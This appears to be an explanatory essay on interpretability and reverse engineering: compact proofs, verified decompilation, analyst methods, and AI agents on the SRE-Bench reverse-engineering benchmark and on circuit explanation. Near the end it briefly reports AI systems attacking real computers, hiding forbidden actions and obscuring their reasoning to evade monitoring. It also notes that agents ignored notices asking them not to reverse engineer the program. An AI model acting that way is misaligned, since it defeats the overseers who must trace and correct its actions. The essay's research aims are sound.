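In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used proofs to test explanations. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP, to pick the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. Running a network on all of the about 16.8 million possible inputs proves its exact accuracy but requires no understanding of how it works. Gross and colleagues reasoned that someone with that understanding should be able to prove a good result with far less calculation.

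They found that the head attends about 3.4 times as strongly to each number as to the number just below it, and copies what it attends to. The network's structure also let them infer its answers on all inputs from simplified inputs containing at most three different numbers.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% |
| Run only simplified inputs | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
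| Also use the explanation of the head to skip cases | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| Also replace part of the calculation with a crude approximation | $2^{21}$ | 0.0003% |

The networks are equally accurate in every row, but the shorter proofs establish less. A proof must assume the worst possible value for anything the explanation leaves out, so errors accumulate as they do in static analysis of the weights. In one case, the resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the true error. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for why the actual errors don't build up, which would be a serious obstacle in a network with many layers.

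Even so, a failed proof can be informative. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) applied the method to networks that had learned to combine elements of a mathematical group, such as the rotations of a shape. Earlier researchers had claimed to understand these networks. The paper's more detailed explanation gave useful bounds for a large fraction of them, and many of the networks where the proof failed did not work as the explanation described.

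People had to write each of these proofs by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to build one automatically from a crosscoder, which is like a sparse autoencoder but covers several layers at once. On a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories, the method gave meaningful bounds for single MLP layers but none for the whole model. Tan and colleagues note that compact proofs and verified circuits remain limited to small models.

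### Agreement without understanding

A proof that two things behave alike doesn't make either of them easier to understand. DeCompCert puts each operation on its own labelled line and joins the lines with `goto`. It would turn the loop in the warehouse function into something like this:

```c
L3: v5 = *(int *)(v1 + 4);   goto L4;
L4: v6 = *(int *)(v1 + 8);   goto L5;
L5: v7 = v5 * v6;            goto L6;
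L6: v3 = v3 + v7;            goto L7;
L7: v1 = v1 + 16;            goto L8;
L8: if (v1 != v2) goto L3; else goto L9;
```

Across all 3,173 contexts, DeCompCert's output had about four times as many words and symbols and 17 times as many local variables as the source, and it contained no structured loops. On a sample of 100 functions, Ghidra's output, which comes with no proof, was closer to the source.

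For circuits, the extreme case is the whole network, which matches its own output on every input but explains nothing. Strict guarantees push a search toward larger circuits. When Hadad and colleagues let each pixel vary five times as much, their digit circuits grew from 15.8 to 28.8 of 31 parts.

Compact proofs discourage this by rewarding brevity, and *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends them for assessing both the accuracy and the simplicity of an explanation. But brevity is only a proxy for understanding. Gross and colleagues say their own proofs taught them nothing fundamentally new about the networks.

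### What a checker for circuits would need

DeCompCert can join nine separate proofs because each intermediate language defines exactly what its programs do, so no error passes from one stage to the next. The steps in an explanation of a circuit usually hold only approximately, so a checker would need to show that their combined error stays small without assuming the worst case at every step.

A similar proof for a circuit would also need an exact statement of the behaviour being explained. DeCompCert compares the whole C program with the whole assembly program, so it needs no description of what the program is for. A circuit is meant to explain only one of the many things a network does, so someone has to specify which inputs count, which outputs matter and what replaces the parts of the network left out of the circuit.

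*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) specifies all of this for the task of closing a quotation. The inputs are 1,280 fixed prompts, the only output that matters is whether a single or a double quotation mark scores higher, and removed edges carry zeros. A short program defines the right answer. In 67 seconds, a verifier confirmed that a three-edge circuit always agreed with the program, that each edge was necessary for some prompts, and that small changes to the circuit's final signals never changed its choice.

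The network was about the size of GPT-2 small. Before the proof, Somani had to remove its normalisation steps, replace the relevant attention heads with small programs and retrain the connections that read from them. The proof therefore applies to the rebuilt network. On a similar task with brackets, Somani found no exact circuit that left out any of the 144 heads.

IOI is harder to specify than closing a quotation. The 15 templates in the original study define a finite set of prompts, which a computer could check one by one, but people care about the behaviour in ordinary English. Anyone writing a specification for that would have to decide whether to include prompts with an extra sentence that repeats the other name, where GPT-2 small ranks the wrong name higher almost a quarter of the time. If the specification includes these prompts and requires the right name, the full model fails it.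 If it requires the model's own answer, the circuit has to reproduce the model's mistakes, and the rule "drop the repeated name" no longer describes what is being checked.

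## How analysts and AI agents cope with large systems

Professional reverse engineers rarely prove anything about a whole program, and they don't try to read all of it. Itay Yona told Neel Nanda in 2022 that a binary is usually a few megabytes to a few hundred megabytes, and that reverse engineering everything in it would be a massive waste of time. Nanda's notes on the conversation, *Analogies between Software Reverse Engineering and Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe what an expert does instead.

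### Reading as little as possible

An expert starts by guessing how the program works, then looks for the few facts that would show which guess is right. Suppose an analyst wants to find the code that decompresses images. Decompression takes a lot of floating-point multiplication (multiplying numbers with fractional parts), which is rare in most other code. The functions that read image files call many other functions, so a call from one of them is only weak evidence. But a block that multiplies heavily and is called by the image-reading code is very likely the decompressor, and the analyst can conclude this without following the block's arithmetic.

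Analysts can also find code by tracing the error message it triggers. Yona's example is the code in Photoshop that rejects a wrong serial number. Windows programs can display such a message by calling a function named `MessageBoxA`, so an analyst can set a debugger to pause the program at each of those calls. When the analyst enters a wrong number and the program pauses, the debugger shows which function made the call, which function called that one, and so on back to the check.

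Beginners tend to work from the bottom up, following every value from register to register. Yona compares them to new chess players who worry about whether each piece is safe, which a strong player sees without effort. Experts think in terms of what a programmer would have written and look closely only at the part that matters, where a vulnerability may depend on whether a function expects a 16-bit or a 32-bit number. Yona also estimates how long an approach should take and switches to another when the time is up, because a dead end is hard to tell from a problem that is nearly solved.

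Daniel Votipka and colleagues found a similar pattern in a 2020 observational interview study of 16 reverse engineers. They divided the engineers' work into three phases: getting an overview of the program, scanning its parts for the relevant ones, and running focused experiments on those. The engineers mostly read code in the first two phases and ran it in the third.

Suppose records have vanished from the warehouse system. An analyst might first list the program's readable text and the system functions it uses, then search for code that deletes records and find `invoice`. The analyst could then run `invoice` in a debugger with 20 units and code 27 and watch the deletion happen, without having read most of the program.

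How far an analyst goes depends on the job. Miuyin Yong Wong and colleagues interviewed 21 professional malware analysts at 18 companies in 2021, classified them by their objectives and described five common workflows. Someone who only has to block a piece of malware can stop much sooner than someone who has to explain the whole attack.

Research on indirect object identification (IOI) went through similar phases. Wang and colleagues chose a behaviour, found the attention heads responsible, and tested their explanation on prompts that repeated the other name. Discovery algorithms such as ACDC automate only the middle phase. Their search is also harder than that of the analyst with the serial number, because only a few places in a program display an error message, while nearly every component of GPT-2 can affect the score of the next word.

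Nanda used the conversation to form a plan for studying networks. Researchers would train a small model to perform the behaviour they care about, work out its mechanism in detail, and scan a large model for the same patterns. Nanda described a match as non-rigorous evidence, much like finding heavy multiplication in a block of code. The plan also depends on both models solving the task the same way.

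### What better tools do for people

Few people have as much experience as Yona, so it matters whether better tools can partly make up for the lack of it. In 2016 Khaled Yakdan and colleagues tested DREAM++, a successor to their goto-free decompiler DREAM. DREAM++ simplified expressions and named variables according to how the code used them. They gave 21 students and nine professional malware analysts six tasks based on real malware. Participants solved three times as many tasks with DREAM++ as with Hex-Rays, and twice as many as with DREAM. So readability made a large practical difference, at least with the decompilers of the time.

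A language model can make code more readable still, but it can also be wrong about what the code does. In *Decompiling the Synergy* (2026), Basque, Doria and colleagues asked 24 novices and 24 experts to analyse two programs of fewer than 500 lines each, and recorded 109 hours of work. Each person had a language model's help on one program, chosen at random, and none on the other. The model could summarise functions, suggest names and look for vulnerabilities. Participants then explained how to obtain a secret file from each program, and the researchers scored the explanations from 0 to 8.

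With the model, novices' understanding rate rose by about 98%. This rate is the score divided by the minutes spent, so the increase doesn't mean that novices understood twice as much. They reached about the same rate as the experts, who gained little from the model. The study had only 24 experts, so it could have missed a modest benefit to them.

The model was most useful for code that implements a well-known algorithm, such as Base64 encoding. It named these functions correctly 85% of the time, compared with 66% for people. For other functions, the figures were 57% and 65%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model sometimes reported vulnerabilities that didn't exist, which misled even experts.

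Better understanding was correlated with names that people worked out themselves, but not with names from the model. This doesn't prove that choosing a name helps, since people who understand a function are also better able to name it, but it suggests that counting names is a poor way to measure an assistant. Basque and colleagues found that experts ended up with 84 names, types and comments per program with the model's help and 54 without it, but they also had more wrong ones with its help.

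Participants used models such as GPT-4o and could read the code but not run it. Newer systems can do both and can work for hours on their own.

### Agents on programs nobody has seen

Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues (2026), in *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity*, tested such agents on SRE-Bench, a set of 19 private programs. Experts spent over 5,000 hours writing the programs and the software that scores them. The programs average about 17,000 lines, and the researchers compiled them in various ways, half of them with protection against analysis, to make 262 binaries. Each binary comes with six tasks that a computer can score:

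- For a compressor that comes without a decompressor, the agent must write one that restores six archives exactly.
- For a game, it must trigger six hidden behaviours that never occur in normal play.
- For a piece of harmless imitation malware, it must remove six kinds of effect without damaging the user's own data.
- For a network program, it must work out a secret protocol well enough to talk to the server.
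- For a device's built-in software, it must gradually take control of the device.

An agent must complete all six tasks to solve a binary. It can use Ghidra, a debugger and other standard tools, but it doesn't learn its score while it works.

Spence and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on this benchmark under two sets of conditions, and it scored 31.5% under one and 55.8% under the other.

| | Public test | Unrestricted test |
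|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity safeguards | on | off |
| Limits on each attempt | 500 steps and six hours | none |
| Software that runs the model | the same simple agent for every model | OpenAI's Codex |
| Attempts at each binary | one | four, averaged |
| Runs without a gradable result | left out | none |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31.5% | 55.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.3% | 88.0% |

Several conditions changed at once, so the comparison doesn't show how much each one contributed. Removing the restrictions wasn't enough by itself, because Sol solved only 5.8% in the unrestricted test at medium reasoning effort, compared with 55.8% at maximum effort.

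OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives unrestricted results of 88.0% for Astra and 55.9% for Sol, which differs from the paper's figure by a tenth of a point. Its table also lists Claude Opus 5 at 12.5%, but that score comes from the public test, so it isn't comparable with the other two.

The public percentages leave out runs that ended without a gradable result. This affects Astra most, because it often refused on safety grounds and had only 181 gradable runs. It solved 149 of those, which is about 57% of all 262 binaries. Vals AI's *SRE Bench* (2026), the public leaderboard, counts a missing result as a failure, which lowers Sol's 31.5% to about 30.5%.

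Progress was still fast. DAPLab's *SRE-Bench*, a project page that predates Astra's results, describes the task as "far from solved" and gives 31.5% as the best result. In the unrestricted test, Astra solved 99.2% of the binaries at least once in four attempts.

An analyst with four answers still has to decide which one to trust. Astra produced both successful and unsuccessful attempts on 69 of the binaries, and only the private scoring software could distinguish them. Sometimes the analyst can check an answer directly, for example by running a new decompressor on archives whose contents are known. Checking that a cleanup tool has removed every trace of some malware is harder.

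### Where the agents struggle

Human analysts find optimised code harder to read, but optimisation hardly affected the four strongest models in the public test. Optimisation changes the patterns in the instructions but not what the code means, so a system that relied on those patterns should have found optimised code harder. This counts against DAPLab's interpretation of the small effect as a sign that agents match patterns instead of reasoning about meaning. Dependence on names is better evidence of shallow reading. Removing the names from a binary lowered the scores of the four weakest models by 50–71% and those of Sol and two Claude models by 10–15%, but it did not lower the score of Astra, the strongest model.

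Protection against analysis made a much larger difference. In the public test, it cut Sol's average from 4.69 tasks out of six to 2.50 and Claude Fable 5.1's from 5.33 to 0.32. Astra's average fell by only 0.10. Spence and colleagues also added notices asking AI systems not to reverse engineer the program. Capable agents saw at once that the notices did nothing, and in one case a notice helped reveal where the protected code was.

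The games are the closest match to the search for a hidden trigger. Someone who only plays the game will never see the six behaviours, so the agent has to search the code for the conditions that trigger them. In the unrestricted test, Sol found all six in about 12% of attempts and Astra in about 68%. However, these agents knew there was something to find, which an analyst who suspects a logic bomb usually doesn't.

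SRE-Bench also doesn't cover the largest software, which can have millions of lines of code. Its tasks are like the questions Yona described, which an agent can answer without reconstructing the whole program. Even so, the cost has fallen considerably. In the public test, Astra took an average of 18 minutes and $13.50 per binary.

### Can agents explain circuits?

Agents can improve quickly at tasks where a computer can check the answer, because developers can train them on the results of the check and discard failed attempts. Matching decompilation provides such a check, as does pairing an untrusted search with a trusted checker. Explanations of attention heads can't be checked this way, so researchers have mostly compared agents' explanations with published ones.

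*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) examined how an agent's explanations of circuits compare with published ones. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 was given the components of six published circuits, from models ranging from GPT-2 small to a seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model, and asked to explain each component. It could see where a head attended, patch its output, and test which words an intermediate signal favoured. In each round it proposed three to five hypotheses and chose experiments to test them, averaging 4.5 rounds and about 14 tool calls per component. Claude then grouped components with similar roles, and another model, GPT-5, judged whether the explanations matched those in the original papers.

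The agent seemed competitive with the human researchers, though it rarely matched them perfectly. But a simpler system, which was given a fixed set of experimental results and wrote its explanation in one go, did about as well. Perhaps the agent's experiments weren't useful, or the scoring couldn't detect their benefits because it covered only the final explanation. Haklay and colleagues note that the agent tested its hypotheses on new kinds of prompt, which the simpler system couldn't do.

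The published explanations used to grade the agent were also imperfect. Earlier work had described one head in a Pythia model as a "previous-token" head, one that attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments didn't consistently support this. When the researchers checked the head on 150 passages of ordinary text, it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. An agent that reported this correctly would have lost marks for disagreeing with the published explanation.

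### Answers from memory

When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about IOI without giving it any experimental results, it listed the heads in the circuit by number and described what they did. GPT-5, the judge, also remembered some of the circuit. During the experiments, Claude hadn't mentioned recognising the task and its explanations contained mistakes, so the scores would not have revealed this prior knowledge.

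To find out how much Claude relied on memory, the researchers mixed its experimental results with scrambled ones. An agent that only repeated the published answer would do equally well at any level of scrambling. Claude's accuracy hardly changed until scrambled values made up about 70% of the mixture, then dropped sharply, so it was using the evidence to some extent. Its good performance with moderate noise is harder to interpret, because the real pattern may still have been visible, or memory may have filled in what was missing.

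Reverse engineering benchmarks that use public software have the same problem. Spence and colleagues tested Sol and the older GPT-5.5 on three compressors, each compiled in eight ways. Both models solved every version of a small private compressor of about 1,100 lines. They also solved every version of a public compressor in which the researchers had changed about 200 lines, at roughly $2 to $3 per version. On the large private compressor, Sol solved seven of the eight versions at about $31 per version, and GPT-5.5 solved three at about $24. The difference is consistent with the models recognising the public program, but the large private compressor also combines six modified compression methods with error correction, so it may be harder.

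Recognising a program is often a legitimate shortcut, much like analysts' use of signatures to identify library functions. An agent that recognises a compressor must still restore the archives exactly, so any mistake about the 200 changed lines will lower its score. In the circuit experiments, however, an explanation recalled from a paper gets full marks if it resembles the paper, even if the paper is wrong.

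Circuit researchers could easily reduce the problem by renumbering the heads within each layer, which leaves the network's output unchanged but makes memorised head numbers useless. An agent could still remember that IOI involves heads that copy names, so a better test would use unpublished tasks and private networks built like InterpBench's. For now, these networks would have to be small.

### Checking explanations without an answer key

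Haklay and colleagues propose a check that doesn't depend on published explanations. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's predictions. The researchers swap the weights that determine where the heads attend (KQ), and separately those that determine what the heads write (OV). The distance between two heads is

$$d(h_1, h_2) = \tfrac12\left(\sqrt{J_{KQ}} + \sqrt{J_{OV}}\right),$$

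where $J$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much the probabilities for the next word change after a swap. A good grouping puts heads close to others in their own group and far from the rest. For a head whose average distance is $a$ to its own group and $b$ to the nearest other group, the score is $(b - a)/\max(a, b)$. With $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.5$, for example, it is 0.6.

On IOI in GPT-2 small, the human researchers' grouping scored 0.21, the agent's groupings averaged 0.03, those of the simpler system −0.08, and random ones −0.28. Groupings with higher scores also tended to agree more with the human one. But this relationship was almost absent on IOI in the Pythia model, and even the human groupings scored no higher than 0.21 on any task. Heads with the same job may encode their signals differently, in which case a swap would disrupt both.

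The swap test also checks only the groups, not their descriptions. An agent could group all the name movers together, describe them as punctuation detectors, and get the same score. SRE-Bench suggests a stricter approach, which is to give the agent a task that requires the right explanation. The agent could predict the model's answers on new kinds of prompt or, much as in the malware cleanup task, remove one behaviour while leaving others intact. A computer could score either result without judging the explanation's wording, so developers could also train agents on these tasks. However, an agent might learn to predict a model's answers well without finding its mechanism.

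Claude Opus 4.1 dates from 2025, so the experiments don't show how well the models of late 2026 would explain circuits. But more capable models won't solve the scoring problem, and they will probably have memorised more of the published answers.

### The dispute over aims

The value of better agents would depend on what people want from interpretability. Olah's ambitious aim was to understand a network's parameters as a whole. In 2025, Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind turned instead to what they call pragmatic interpretability. They work on problems that directly affect whether advanced AI goes well and where their skills give them an advantage, and they test their progress empirically.

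Lindsey gave more specific reasons for Anthropic's change of priorities in December 2026. AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators needed to know what had influenced those decisions. Models were also getting better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write may reveal less in future. OpenAI reports a related problem with Astra, whose written reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's when it was told to evade monitoring in tests. Anthropic's team now concentrates on detecting misbehaviour that doesn't appear in the text and tracing its causes, while continuing some basic research.

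Hendrycks and Hiscott, who doubt that a short enough explanation exists, reject more of the original programme. They recommend working from the top down, starting with patterns of activity across the whole network. Yona uses "top down" in a slightly different sense. The experts Yona describes start with a broad guess but examine individual instructions when a detail matters, which they can do because they already know how processors and compilers behave.

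Experience with software therefore supports asking targeted questions, but not abandoning detailed research. Nanda wrote in 2022 that researchers were still mostly building intuitions by taking networks apart. Giving up that work too early could leave them with few good guesses to start from.

The ambitious aim still has supporters. Cammarata, who argues that well-designed networks already have understandable neurons, works at Goodfire, an interpretability company. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI's chief executive took particular interest in that research while the two companies discussed a possible acquisition or partnership. His interest suggests that the aim has some appeal, but it isn't evidence that the aim will succeed.

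Yona called full reverse engineering a waste of time because an expert's time is scarce. Cheap AI agents weaken this practical objection, since a company could run thousands of them on a single network. But they would produce far more explanations than people could review, so the effort would be worthwhile only if researchers had a reliable way to find the wrong ones.

The weakness of targeted work is that it needs a starting point. An investigator who knows that a model attacked a website can start with the record of that attack and work backwards, as an analyst does from an error message. Someone who has to certify that a model contains no hidden trigger has no such record, because the trigger may never have fired or may not exist.
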